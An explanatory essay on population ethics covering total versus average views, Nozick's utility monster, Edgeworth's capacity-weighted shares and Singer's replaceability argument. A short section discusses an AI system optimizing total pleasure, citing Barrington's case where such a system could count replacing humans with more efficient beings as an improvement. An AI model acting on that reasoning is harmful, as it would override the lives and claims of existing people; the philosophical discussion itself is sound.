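# Utility monsters, super-beneficiaries and the replacement of existing humans

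## What a total-pleasure objective counts and what it leaves out

A total-pleasure objective is the goal of maximizing the sum of pleasure minus pain over all beings that will ever exist. It is the core of classical utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Two worries about it date from the 1970s. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more well-being from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Peter Singer examined replaceability, the claim that creating a new being with a life at least as good can make up for painlessly killing an existing one. Both worries can arise without computers, but some philosophers now take seriously the prospect of digital minds, which would run on computer hardware and have well-being that matters. Such minds might get far more pleasure than humans do from the same resources. A powerful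 AI system might also pursue such an objective.

### Pleasure, acts and sums

Hedonism about well-being is the view that how well a life goes for the one living it depends only on its balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains that Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. A being's hedonic capacity therefore depends on how intense its pleasures can be and how long they can last, and more intensity can always make up for less duration, and vice versa. The entry illustrates this with a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If the oyster's pleasure is a thousandth as intense as the human's, any oyster life longer than 80,000 years is better on this view. Many people would refuse the oyster's life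 however long it lasted, but some hedonists accept the result.

Hedonism is a view about what is good for someone, and act utilitarianism adds a view about what people should do. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) defines the combined theory as the view that an act is right exactly when, and because, nothing else the agent could do would leave a greater surplus of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry breaks the classical theory into eleven claims, including that only consequences matter, that an act is right only if its consequences are the best available, and that equal benefits count equally whoever gets them. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a critic can drop one and keep the rest.

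One of the eleven concerns population. If the number of people is fixed, the largest total and the largest average come to the same thing. They separate once a choice affects how many people there will be. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, noticed that many utilitarians had overlooked this, and concluded that the quantity to maximize was the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write the rival formulas with N for the number of individuals who ever live and Q for their average well-being:

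- Total view: value = N × Q, which is the same as adding up everyone's lifetime well-being.
- Average view: value = Q.

Another alternative still adds up well-being, but only for beings whose existence does not depend on the decision. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the prior existence view. The sum then includes everyone alive now and future people who will be born whatever the agent does.

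- Prior existence view: value = the sum of well-being over those who exist on every available option.

This example compares three things that could happen to a hundred existing people. The numbers are invented, and each stands for a whole lifetime's pleasure minus pain.

| Option | Existing people | New people | Total | Average | Prior existence sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave things alone | 100 at 10 | none | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
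| B: add many | 100 at 8 | 400 at 5 | 2,800 | 5.6 | 800 |
| C: kill painlessly and replace | 100 at 4 | 100 at 20 | 2,400 | 12 | 400 |

From best to worst, the total view ranks the options B, C, A. The average view ranks them C, A, B, and the prior existence view ranks them A, B, C. Each view ranks a different option first, even though the facts and the account of well-being are the same in all three rankings.

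In option C, the first hundred people lose 600 units of pleasure and the newcomers gain 2,000. On the total view this is a net gain of 1,400, a figure that doesn't show that one group lost while the other gained. Swapping any two people's scores leaves the total unchanged, because the formula doesn't include who each person is or who was there first. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that, on the total view, it is intrinsically better to create a new person at level 100 than to raise an existing person from level 1 to level 100, since the first adds 100 units and the second adds 99.

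Utilitarians regard it as a strength that a total-pleasure objective ignores whose pleasure it counts. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook on the theory, defines impartiality as the view that a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is. The same principle rules out discounting people for their nationality, sex or date of birth. Critics object to the step from saying that nobody counts for less to saying that anybody can be replaced. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, objects that impersonal totals treat persons as mere containers of good. A formula in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) illustrates the disputed step by multiplying each being's well-being by a weight before adding. Egoism gives oneself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarianism gives every sentient creature a weight of 1. An agent with the utilitarian weights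 would accept its own replacement by anything that yielded slightly more well-being overall.

### Transfer, creation and killing

Discussions of super-efficient enjoyers often conflate three questions: whether to transfer resources to such beings, whether to create them, and whether to kill existing people to make room for them. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Transfer is the oldest of these. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked how to divide a fixed stock of resources among a fixed set of people to produce the most happiness. By Edgeworth's definition, an individual has a greater capacity for happiness if the same resources bring that individual more pleasure, and the same additional resources bring more additional pleasure. Edgeworth also assumed diminishing returns. If the stock is handed out in small portions,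 each to whoever gains most from it, the most capable get the first portions. As their returns fall, the next most capable eventually gain more from a portion and start to receive them too. The process stops when everyone's last portion yields the same pleasure, with the more capable holding more. For example, if pleasure equals capacity times the square root of resources, a being with twice the capacity ends up with four times the resources.

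Under those assumptions, the less capable get something. Edgeworth even expected equal shares in a famine, because he assumed that having nothing at all is infinitely painful. But the share of the less capable depends on the shape of the curve relating resources to pleasure. They have no claim of their own to a minimum, and with a different curve they could lose nearly everything. The total, average and prior existence views have the same implications in this case, because the same people exist however resources are divided.

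The total, average and prior existence views differ on when it is good to create a new life. On the total view, any new life with more pleasure than pain is an improvement in itself, and the more pleasure the new being gets from the same resources, the better. On the average view, a new life is an improvement only if it raises average pleasure. On the prior existence view, the new being's own pleasure is no reason to create it, though its usefulness to others might be.

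The total view and the prior existence view also disagree about killing existing beings to make room for new ones. On the total view, this is justified whenever the replacements' gain exceeds the loss, counting side effects such as fear and grief. The prior existence view does not count the replacements' pleasure, so that pleasure cannot justify the killing. The theory of well-being matters too. Singer notes that a preference utilitarian, who counts satisfied desires instead of pleasure, can point to a victim's wish to go on living, which a new being's arrival does not satisfy.

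One can also reject replacing humans without disputing which outcome is better. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington describes an agent that believes some population of highly efficient beings would be more valuable than any given population of humans, but still will not kill the humans because it has an absolute duty not to. Showing that a world without humans would contain more value therefore does not show that anyone may bring it about.

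One weakness of the prior existence view, as a way to protect existing people, is that it excludes the pleasure of super-efficient beings only while their existence is still undecided. Once someone has created them, their pleasure counts in full, and depriving humans for their sake becomes a question of transfer between existing beings.

Singer himself raises the other weakness, using the example of climate policy. Suppose the present generation keeps burning cheap fuel and makes life in later centuries much worse, though still worth living. A policy that large changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people of the twenty-third century would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so the dirty one did not make them worse off. On the prior existence view, it is therefore hard to find anything wrong with what the present generation did. Singer concludes that the lives of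 people who might have existed must count for something, which is a step back towards the total view.

### Giving the objective to an AI system

Machine-learning engineers use an objective function to specify what a system should achieve. The function assigns a number to each possible result, and training or planning searches for whatever scores highest. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, treats utility functions, reward functions and loss functions as kinds of objective function. A system with a total-pleasure objective would estimate, for each course of action, the pleasure minus pain of every being that will ever exist, and take the course with the highest expected total.

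Researchers have built a small part of a total-pleasure objective. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and others, introduced a dataset with about 23,000 pairs of examples for training language models to score how pleasant a described situation is. A model does well if it gives the higher score to the situation people find more pleasant. This is far from the full objective, because the scores follow human judgements about written scenarios and don't measure what anyone feels, and nobody adds them up across a population.

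The handover would also change how the theory is used. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which an agent follows when choosing. Almost all utilitarians advise people not to calculate sums in daily life but to follow rules such as not lying and not killing, because deliberate calculation is slow and prone to error. A system that directly optimizes the sum uses the criterion as its decision procedure. The usual reason for following the rules also weakens as the system gets better at calculating.

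Barrington gives an example in which the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could instead support a million beings, each ten times happier. Total happiness would then be 100,000 times larger without the humans, and any system trained to optimize well-being might, without malfunctioning, count their replacement as a substantial improvement.

Choosing a different formula does not solve the problem. Eckersley draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one implication that most people find very hard to accept. Maximizing the total favours a vast population of lives barely worth living over a smaller and very happy one. Maximizing the average can favour adding a few tortured people over adding many happy ones. Eckersley argues that letting the machine learn its objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if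 it still learns a single complete ranking. Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective, so that the system treats some comparisons as unsettled.

Few people working on AI alignment recommend a single ethical theory. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of that literature, reports growing interest in combining several ethical frameworks. The pure total-pleasure objective is mainly useful as a clear case for seeing which assumption produces which result.

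### What the worry takes for granted

A total-pleasure objective assumes that pleasures in different minds are comparable. Jones's choices can show which of two things Jones prefers, but not whether Jones's pleasure is stronger than Smith's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism describes the debate over this problem as still raging. Sidgwick admitted that the whole method depends on comparability, because adding quantities without a common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity".

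Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a being can notice, with each unit counting the same for everyone. This is already doubtful as a way to compare humans. With artificial minds, a designer could multiply a mind's score just by making it notice finer differences in pleasure.

Judging transfers requires only a common unit of welfare. Judging creation and replacement also requires a common zero, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. Suppose the zero in the table above really lies at what the table calls 4. The totals fall to 600 for A, 800 for B and 1,600 for C, and replacement overtakes expansion as the best option, even though nobody's life has changed. When many lives are involved, small disagreements about which lives are worth living can determine which option is best.

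A total-pleasure objective also assumes that pleasures add up. Some philosophers deny that they do, at least without limit. They hold that no number of mild headaches prevented outweighs one life saved. If they are right, a very large number of small pleasures may never give a reason to take a life. This argument is weaker when a single being's own pleasure is enormous.

Finally, the rival beings count only if they feel something. A machine that acts delighted but has no experiences adds nothing to total pleasure, so replacing humanity with such machines would be a disaster by the objective's own measure. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find such minds likely or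 important. Possibility in principle is also a much weaker claim than that any particular system has experiences, let alone intense ones.

Even if artificial systems feel, it may be unclear how many minds there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that one piece of hardware or software may serve many roles at once, which makes it hard to say where one subject ends and the next begins. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the average view than for the total view. If a thousand units of pleasure occur in a data centre, the total is a thousand whether they belong to one mind or to fifty, but the average is a thousand if there is one mind and twenty if there are fifty.

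## Nozick's utility monster of 1974 and the replies to it

Nearly a century before Nozick, Edgeworth argued that those who get more pleasure from resources should have more of them, and he was content with that conclusion. Nozick exaggerated the same conclusion and presented it as a reason to reject utilitarianism.

### Edgeworth's unequal shares

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth compared dividing wealth among people to dividing a fixed quantity of fuel among engines to get as much energy as possible. One engine is more efficient than another if it yields more total energy whenever the two burn the same amount of fuel. Edgeworth asks whether the more efficient engines should get more fuel always, sometimes or never. The answer depends on how much energy each engine would add with the next litre. An efficient engine might get a great deal of energy from its first litre and very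 little from its tenth, in which case the tenth should go to another engine, even a less efficient one.

Edgeworth's definition of capacity closes this gap for people because it covers each addition to a person's resources as well as the total. It follows that the more capable should have "more means and more pleasure". In the 1879 version of the argument, Edgeworth claimed only that they should have "more means".

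According to Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, the idea goes back to Edgeworth's first book, published in 1877, which gave it a formula:

- pleasure = k × (f(y) − f(β))

Here y is what a being receives, β is the least it can receive and still feel any pleasure, f is a function that keeps rising but ever more slowly, and k is the being's capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth believed that k rises with evolution, so that Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla of the day, did not "count for one". He was guessing how much pleasure the gorilla could feel, not giving less weight to the pleasure it did feel.

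A being with a large capacity for pleasure may also need more food to stay alive. Edgeworth thought a hundred philosophers would be happier than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food for the monkeys might not keep even twenty philosophers alive. A being's capacity for pleasure is therefore a poor guide to how much pleasure a given amount of food will produce.

Edgeworth also ranked humans in this way. He defended the privileges of birth, of talent, of "civilised above savage" and of men over women by appeal to "supposed differences of capacity", and he preferred extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness to equal suffrage. In the same essay he derived a rule that everyone above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and everyone below it none. The historian of economics Peter Newman regarded the eugenics as a later addition to a gentler theory. Baccini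 disagrees, and argues that the theory was based on a ranking of beings from the start. Edgeworth's evidence for the ranking was little more than a belief in heredity, and he admitted that people could judge capacity only roughly. But the derivation is valid whether or not the ranking is true, so anyone who wants a larger share for some group need only assume that the group has more capacity for happiness.

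Some of the lower classes might have to give up happiness for the higher, but not to the point of starvation, because the luxuries of the rich "could not weigh much against the privations of the least favoured". Nozick's monster is a being whose pleasures could outweigh those privations.

### The passage on monsters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that people's rights act as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of violating them. The utility monster appears in his discussion of animals, which interest him because hardly anyone thinks such strict limits protect them.

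Nozick first tries to show that animals matter morally. Suppose you feel like snapping your fingers to music, but you know that by a strange causal connection this will kill 10,000 contented cows. Or suppose you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to swing it has a cow's head in the way. If the fun does not justify the killing, animals matter at least somewhat. Nozick then considers "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". This position allows people to sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to other animals or to humans is greater than the loss, but never to sacrifice a human for anyone's benefit.

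A consistent utilitarian would not split the population in this way. Nozick pictures utilitarianism as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each creature. Each cell holds the net pleasure the policy would bring the creature, and the right policy is the one whose row has the largest sum. Every column counts equally. If animals have less capacity for pleasure and pain than humans, the numbers in their columns will be smaller, and the animals will matter less to the result for that reason alone. By the same logic, a creature whose numbers were far larger than a human's would matter far more.

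On the next page, Nozick introduces the monsters, beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than the others lose. He objects that utilitarianism then seems to require that everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Later writers often misquote the first phrase. For example, *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta 2021) has "sums of utility", while the book and *Constraints and Animals*, a separate reprint of these pages, both have "gains in utility". "Gains" is the more helpful word because a being can gain a great deal without becoming happy, and several of the replies to Nozick depend on this.

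Nozick gives the monster no personality. It doesn't have to be greedy, demand anything, or think it deserves more than others. It might not even know anyone is giving anything up.

In the following sentence, Nozick puts humans in the monster's place. People might be "utility devourers" towards animals, always gaining more from each animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. The split position would then allow people to sacrifice animals almost without limit, which Nozick thinks makes animals "too subordinate to persons". He also holds that the extra benefits Americans get from eating meat do not justify eating it. In his next paragraph, Nozick considers whether one may kill a person and substitute someone equally happy.

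### How much the monster takes

Nozick gives no numbers, but suppose that a human gets √x units of pleasure from x units of resources, and that the monster gets k times as much from the same amount. To maximize total pleasure, as in Edgeworth's division, the next unit of resources must add the same pleasure whoever receives it. A human with x units gets about 1/(2√x) from the next one, and a monster with m units gets about k/(2√m). Setting these equal gives m = k²x, so the monster should have k² times as much as each human. With n humans, its share of all resources is k²/(k² + n).

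For a hundred humans and one monster, the results are as follows.

| k | Monster's share of resources | Each human's resources, compared with an equal split | Each human's pleasure, compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.5% | 71% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

At k = 1,000, an equal split that gives everyone one unit of resources produces 1,100 units of pleasure, 1,000 of them the monster's. The division that maximizes total pleasure produces about 10,050 units. The humans' part falls from 100 units to one, a very small loss relative to the total.

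The monster needs a larger k to take the same share when there are more humans. With eight billion humans, it needs a k of about 89,000 to take half of everything and about 890,000 to take 99%.

With the square root, the best division also always leaves each human something, because someone with almost nothing gets a very large benefit from the first small amount. Constant returns remove this protection. If a human gets one unit of pleasure from every unit of resources and the monster gets k, the best division gives the monster everything as soon as k is above 1. Even a being that is one per cent more efficient than everyone else gets all the resources, because a human's next unit does no more good however poor that human becomes.

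Barta sorts monsters by the shapes of these curves. In one mixed case, humans have diminishing returns, as before, while the monster gets half a unit of pleasure from every unit of resources, however many it already has. Humans come first until each has one unit, because up to that point they gain more than the monster would. Everything after that goes to the monster. Humans are better off than under Nozick's monster, but if the world's resources double, they get none of the increase.

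Nozick specifies no curve. The phrase "any sacrifice" simply stipulates that the monster wins every time.

### Whether anyone can imagine it

Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, argues that giving everything to the monster while the rest of humanity goes without would produce the greatest total only if the monster's life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He objects that people cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way" and so cannot use it to test a moral principle.

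"Millions" is, if anything, too low. In the square-root example with eight billion humans, a monster that takes only half of the resources gets more than five billion times the pleasure an ordinary person would get from an equal share.

Parfit's complaint is that we cannot imagine the monster, not that it could never exist. In the same essay, he denies that a principle can escape a bad implication merely because nobody can bring the bad outcome about. His example is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters and so has to regard the painless destruction of all life as the best outcome. Pointing out that nobody can do this would be no defence. Barta replies to Parfit that a merely possible monster is enough to count against a theory, and that somebody may one day build an artificial one. This does not answer the 1986 version of the argument,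 since Parfit already accepts that merely possible cases count. Parfit also offers another monster, which people supposedly can imagine, an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

If Parfit is right, Nozick loses a counterexample to utilitarianism. But this doesn't support the utilitarian verdict, because someone who can't imagine the monster's life is no better able to judge that sacrificing everyone to it would be right than that it would be wrong.

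The problem can also be avoided, because a monster doesn't need a wonderful life. Suppose we subtract a trillion units from the monster's pleasure at every level of resources in the square-root example. Its life is now dreadful whatever it receives, but each extra unit of resources still adds as much pleasure as before, so the best division is the same. Parfit's test concerns how good the monster's life is overall, but the division that gives the largest total depends only on how much each extra unit adds, as it did with each extra litre for Edgeworth's engines.

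### Long lives

People who live longer than others are a realistic example of this. They can get more out of extra resources without being capable of any unusual pleasure.

Suppose everyone has the same curve relating a year's resources to a year's pleasure, U, with diminishing returns. Being dead counts as zero, and whoever divides the resources knows how long each person will live. Someone who lives K times as long as normal must spread a lifetime's resources over K times as many years, so x units produce lifetime pleasure of K × U(x/K). An ordinary person with the same x units gets U(x). An extra unit adds more pleasure for the long-lived person, who has less to spend each year. Total pleasure is greatest when everyone has the same resources per year, which means giving the long-lived person K times as much over a lifetime.

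With N ordinary people and O people who live K times as long, each ordinary person ends up with (N + O)/(N + OK) of an equal lifetime share. One person who lived twelve times as long as each of a hundred others, roughly the position of the biblical Methuselah, would still leave the others with 90% of an equal share. So no single person becomes a utility monster just by living a long time, but a large group might. If half the population lived nineteen times as long as the rest, the rest would each get a tenth of an equal share.

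Real differences are much smaller. In Australia the median age at death is about 84 for women and 78 for men. If we split the population at the median, the longer-lived half live about 40% longer than the shorter-lived half, so K is 1.4 and the shorter-lived half would get 83% of an equal share.

The transfer takes resources from people who die early and gives them to people who already have more years, for the same reason as in Nozick's case, though few people would liken it to being sacrificed to a monster. Critics of utilitarianism can disagree about whether the problem is the reason for the transfer or only its size. The result also depends on diminishing returns within each year. With constant returns, a unit of resources would produce the same pleasure in a short life as in a long one, so longevity would make no difference to the division.

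### A monster in agony

The most developed reply is Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), which first separates the monster from two older complaints about utilitarianism. One is that the theory demands too much sacrifice from people, however deserving the beneficiaries. The other is that it allows people to violate some individuals' rights for the benefit of others. Plenty of other cases would illustrate either complaint. In Chappell's view, the monster adds the apparent absurdity of one individual's interests outweighing everyone else's combined.

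Chappell then suggests that there may be a limit to how well a life can go. If so, the benefit to one individual who starts from a neutral level can never outweigh terrible harm to billions. Readers who try to imagine the monster may instead imagine a creature below this limit, somewhat happier than a happy human. They correctly judge that sacrificing humanity to that creature would be dreadful. But it would be dreadful in utilitarian terms too, so their judgement is no evidence against utilitarianism.

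An obvious answer is to spread the benefits over time, so that each sacrifice gives the monster another century of excellent life. Chappell doubts that this helps. Suppose you can either have fifty more good years for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more good years and instant death, with no frailty from ageing in either case. Taking the gamble seems foolish, which suggests that a hundred more years are not worth twice as much to a person as fifty. This is perhaps because people can finish the projects that matter most to them within a normal lifespan, and further years are only a minor bonus.

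Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure matters, cannot use this argument. On their view, a hundred equally pleasant years contain exactly twice the pleasure of fifty, and the two options are equally good. Finished projects count only for the pleasure they bring. A hedonist could still say that pleasure can only get so intense, but that would not limit how long it lasts. So the ceiling may protect some kinds of utilitarianism, but it does little to protect a total-pleasure objective, which rests on hedonism.

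Chappell's second move is to lower the monster's starting point. Following Parfit, Chappell holds that there can be no plausible limit on how bad suffering gets as it accumulates. Chappell imagines a being that lives for an extremely long time, cannot die, and suffers horribly at every moment. Someone has a large stock of unowned resources to distribute, and any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would instead spare this being a year of agony. The being should then get everything, because that produces the greatest total well-being. Chappell finds this very plausible, and many readers will probably agree. If so, it is not absurd in itself for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

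Chappell also considers a harder case, in which people already hold the resources and need them to live. To exclude effects on later generations, Chappell stipulates that humanity has only a few years left anyway. People can enjoy those years or die early to relieve the being's remaining suffering. Chappell concedes that it is much less obvious here that humanity ought to sacrifice itself, but defends that verdict. Chappell suspects its critics of a bias towards the status quo, since the resources began in human hands only by luck. That charge is fair for a surplus, but less so for the food that keeps a person alive. A critic can think that people have a special claim to their own lives without believing that the present distribution of goods is just.

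Another dispute is about spreading benefits widely. Suppose the suffering being is at −220, nine others are at −200, and there are ten units of resources. Each unit can relieve either two points of suffering for the worst-off being or one point for anyone else.

| Division | Worst-off being | Each of the nine others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | −220 | −200 | −2,020 |
| One unit each | −218 | −199 | −2,009 |
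| All ten to the worst off | −200 | −200 | −2,000 |

Giving everything to the worst off produces the greatest total and also leaves everyone equal. Some people still prefer to give one unit to each, so that everyone gets something. Chappell thinks this confuses fairness with identical treatment, which is fair only when people's needs are the same. This seems right for these numbers. But sharing out the units produces nine fewer points of relief, and the two options leave people in similar positions, so we can't learn much from the example about cases in which nearly everyone loses everything.

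### Monsters for other theories

If people would refuse the blissful monster but help the one in agony, they are presumably responding to how well off each was to begin with. Chappell connects this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this explanation, Nozick's example adds no separate objection to utilitarianism. It relies on the ordinary thought that the badly off should come first, which utilitarians already had to answer.

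Some arithmetic shows how far the explanation goes. A prioritarian puts each being's well-being through a function that flattens as well-being rises, and then adds up the results. Take the earlier example with a hundred humans and a monster with k = 1,000, and let the function be another square root. The monster should now have k^(2/3) times each human's share, which is a hundred times, and it takes half of the resources instead of 99.99%. That is a big improvement for the humans, but a monster with a k of one million would still take 99%. With a logarithm, which flattens faster, the monster gets an equal share and no more, whatever its k. Multiplying its pleasure by k only adds a constant to its score, and a constant has no effect on who should get the next unit. (The logarithm works only for lives with more pleasure than pain.)

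So mild priority for the worse off makes Nozick's monster smaller, and strong priority gets rid of it. Someone who objects to the monster however large k becomes must either favour strong priority or object for some other reason.

Giving strong priority to the worse off invites a similar objection. Chappell mentions the philosopher Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", which is so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to everyone. Suppose that one unit of relief for this being counts a million times as much as one unit of well-being for anyone else. One may then take a hundred units from each of 9,000 people to relieve it by a single unit. A priority monster can be very bad at turning resources into well-being, as long as it is miserable enough. The logarithm used against Nozick's monster has the same problem, since it gives almost unlimited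 weight to anyone whose pleasure is close to zero.

The maximin principle is the extreme form of giving priority to the worse off. John Rawls used it for the distribution of goods such as income, but applied to well-being it ranks outcomes by the position of whoever is worst off and ignores everyone else. A blissful monster is harmless under this rule, because it has no claim on anything while someone else is worse off. Maximin is instead vulnerable to a being that gains a tiny benefit from whatever it receives but always remains the worst off. If giving it everyone else's possessions would raise its well-being by a thousandth of a unit, maximin favours doing so, as long as nobody else sinks to its level. Barta reads Nozick as making a similar objection to Rawls, with the least advantaged making unlimited demands on everyone else.

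These theories differ in the kind of being that can take everything. Under the total view, it is a being that gains a lot from each unit; under strong prioritarianism, a being in a terrible state that gains something; and under maximin, whoever is worst off and gains anything at all. Replacing the total view with one of the others therefore changes which kind of monster is a problem. An agonized monster may be easier to accept than a blissful one, but the people who give up resources to relieve it could lose just as much.

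### What is left of the objection

None of these replies answers the complaint about rights, but that complaint never depended on the monster. Shortly before introducing the monster, Nozick denies that one may inflict some suffering on a person to spare another person slightly greater suffering. Anyone who agrees will object to a transfer at k = 1.01 as firmly as at k = 1,000. The complaint about demandingness doesn't depend on the monster either, since a world with many desperately poor people already makes utilitarianism very demanding for the rich.

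An objection remains even when nobody's rights are at stake and nobody has to give anything up. Suppose a cargo of unclaimed goods washes ashore on an island where a hundred poor people live alongside one blissful being, who would get far more out of every crate than they would. On the total view, the being should have the cargo. Many people will object, and their reason can't be theft or excessive sacrifice. If they would have given the cargo to a being in agony, their reason can't be that one individual outweighs many either. They object to giving more to someone who already has a marvellous life while others have poor ones.

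Chappell regards this as a comfortable result for utilitarians, who have faced prioritarian objections before. But a total-pleasure objective gives the same answer for the blissful being and the agonized one if each gains the same amount from every crate, because a unit of relief adds as much to the sum as a unit of joy. If people's judgement changes when only the starting point changes, it depends on something the sum leaves out. The negative monster therefore weakens Nozick's claim that one being should never outweigh everyone else, but it also illustrates more clearly what prioritarians think is missing from the total.

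As Chappell notes, utilitarians can reply that the preference for the worse off is a useful rule of thumb. Among ordinary humans, the poorest usually gain the most from an extra coin, so helping them first usually increases total well-being. The rule would fail for a monster, which by stipulation gains more than the poor do. This could well be why people have the intuition, but it would explain the intuition equally well if prioritarianism were true. The reply therefore lets utilitarians explain the intuition while keeping their view, but it doesn't show that the objection is mistaken.

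## Singer's replaceability argument, from 1979 to 2025

In the paragraph after the one about utility monsters, Nozick asks whether a utilitarian could object to killing people painlessly in the night, so long as nobody announced it beforehand. He then supposes that the killer immediately replaces the victim, by having a child or, as in science fiction, by creating a full-grown adult. The replacement will be as happy as the victim would have been over the rest of their life, so total happiness does not fall and its distribution does not change.

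A utilitarian might reply that such killings would terrify everyone else. Nozick doubts that utilitarians can base a ban on murder on a fear they must consider irrational, since on their view the world loses nothing. But people can sensibly dread losing forty happy years, even if someone else will enjoy forty equally happy years instead, because they are the ones who lose them. The reply still makes the wrongness of murder depend on whether other people find out, and few people think murder is wrong for that reason.

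### Pigs, children and organ clones

The idea that a new life can make up for a death is older than Nozick's question, and people used it to defend eating meat. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because nobody would breed pigs if nobody ate them. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this "the logic of the larder", as Delon (2016) recounts in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*. Salt thought it was confused to compare a life with no life at all, because a being must exist before anything can be good or bad for it. He concluded that creating a pig does it no favour.

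Nozick answers the same defence of meat with a parallel case about people. Suppose every couple may have only a fixed number of children, and a couple who have reached the limit propose to have one more, then kill and eat it when it is three, or twenty-three. The child would get some years of life it would not otherwise have had. Nozick thinks this does not justify the killing, because people who exist have claims, even against those who created them in order to violate those claims.

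Delon separates two versions of the defence. In one, the pig's short, happy life is good enough for the pig itself to make up for its early death. In the other, the death is a loss to this pig, but the next pig's happiness makes up for it in the world as a whole. Salt's objection affects only the version about what is good for the pig. Singer had sided with Salt in *Animal Liberation* (1975), but changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979). The argument he took up there is about the world as a whole. On a total-pleasure objective, it has five steps:

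1. Every pleasure adds to the total, whoever feels it.
2. Painlessly killing a being removes the pleasure it would have felt in the rest of its life.
3. Creating another being adds the pleasure of that being's whole life.
4. If the new life adds at least as much as the killing removes, and the new being would not have existed without the killing, the total is no lower.
5. Side effects aside, the killing is therefore not wrong.

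The argument does not cover every death, because of the condition in step 4. Selling a pig pays for raising the next one, but catching a wild fish does not cause anyone to breed another. If the newcomer would be happier than the victim, the total view makes replacement a duty and not just permissible. Singer's teacher R. M. Hare accepted this for farm animals. He also said he would prefer the life of a trout on a small English fish farm to that of almost any wild fish, and to not existing.

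Singer describes the thought behind the argument with a metaphor in which sentient beings are receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one does not matter as long as its contents go into another without spilling. He warns readers not to take this too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a precious liquid, cannot exist without someone to feel it. But the metaphor accurately reflects how the argument counts pleasure. Suppose a pasture has room for one cow at a time. Over twenty years, it could support one cow that lives for twenty years, or ten cows in a row that live for two years each. If every year is equally pleasant, the total pleasure is the same. Singer and Jim Mason noted that even humanely raised cattle die very young, before they have matured, mated or cared for calves. On the total view, this matters only if a cow's later years are happier than its early ones.

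Singer thought the argument gave meat-eaters little support. It does not justify factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden to them than a benefit. If it is good to create happy animals, it is also hard to say why we should not replace nearly all humans with as many small, happy animals as possible. And any argument of this kind that justifies replacing animals also justifies replacing humans at a similar mental level.

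To illustrate this last point, Singer imagines a society in which parents can order a clone of each newborn child. Technicians modify the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones live apart from other people, happy and well cared for, until surgeons painlessly kill them and use their organs to prolong the lives of the people they were cloned from. The fees pay for the next generation of clones. When Buddhists object, a modern Stephen can reply that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs, since there would be no clones if all the world were Buddhist. Singer sees no way to accept this argument for pigs and reject it for clones, unless membership of the human species matters in itself, which he denies.

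According to McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, Singer had concluded by 1985 at the latest that human fetuses and newborn infants were replaceable too, and people vilified him more for this claim than for the one about animals.

### Parfit's two women

Singer's main support for counting beings who do not yet exist was a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that will make her child's life significantly worse, though still well worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. Another woman, who is about to stop using contraception, learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but that it cannot be cured. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child instead. The first woman does not take the pill, the second does not wait, and each has a child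 with the defect.

Singer agrees with Parfit that the two women act equally wrongly. But only the woman who refused the pill has harmed her child. If the other woman's child complains, she can reply that if she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and this one would never have existed. So the wrong she did must have something to do with the healthier child she could have had, whom the prior existence view doesn't count. Singer concludes, as he does from climate policy, that people who might have existed must count for something, and he describes this as a step closer to accepting replaceability.

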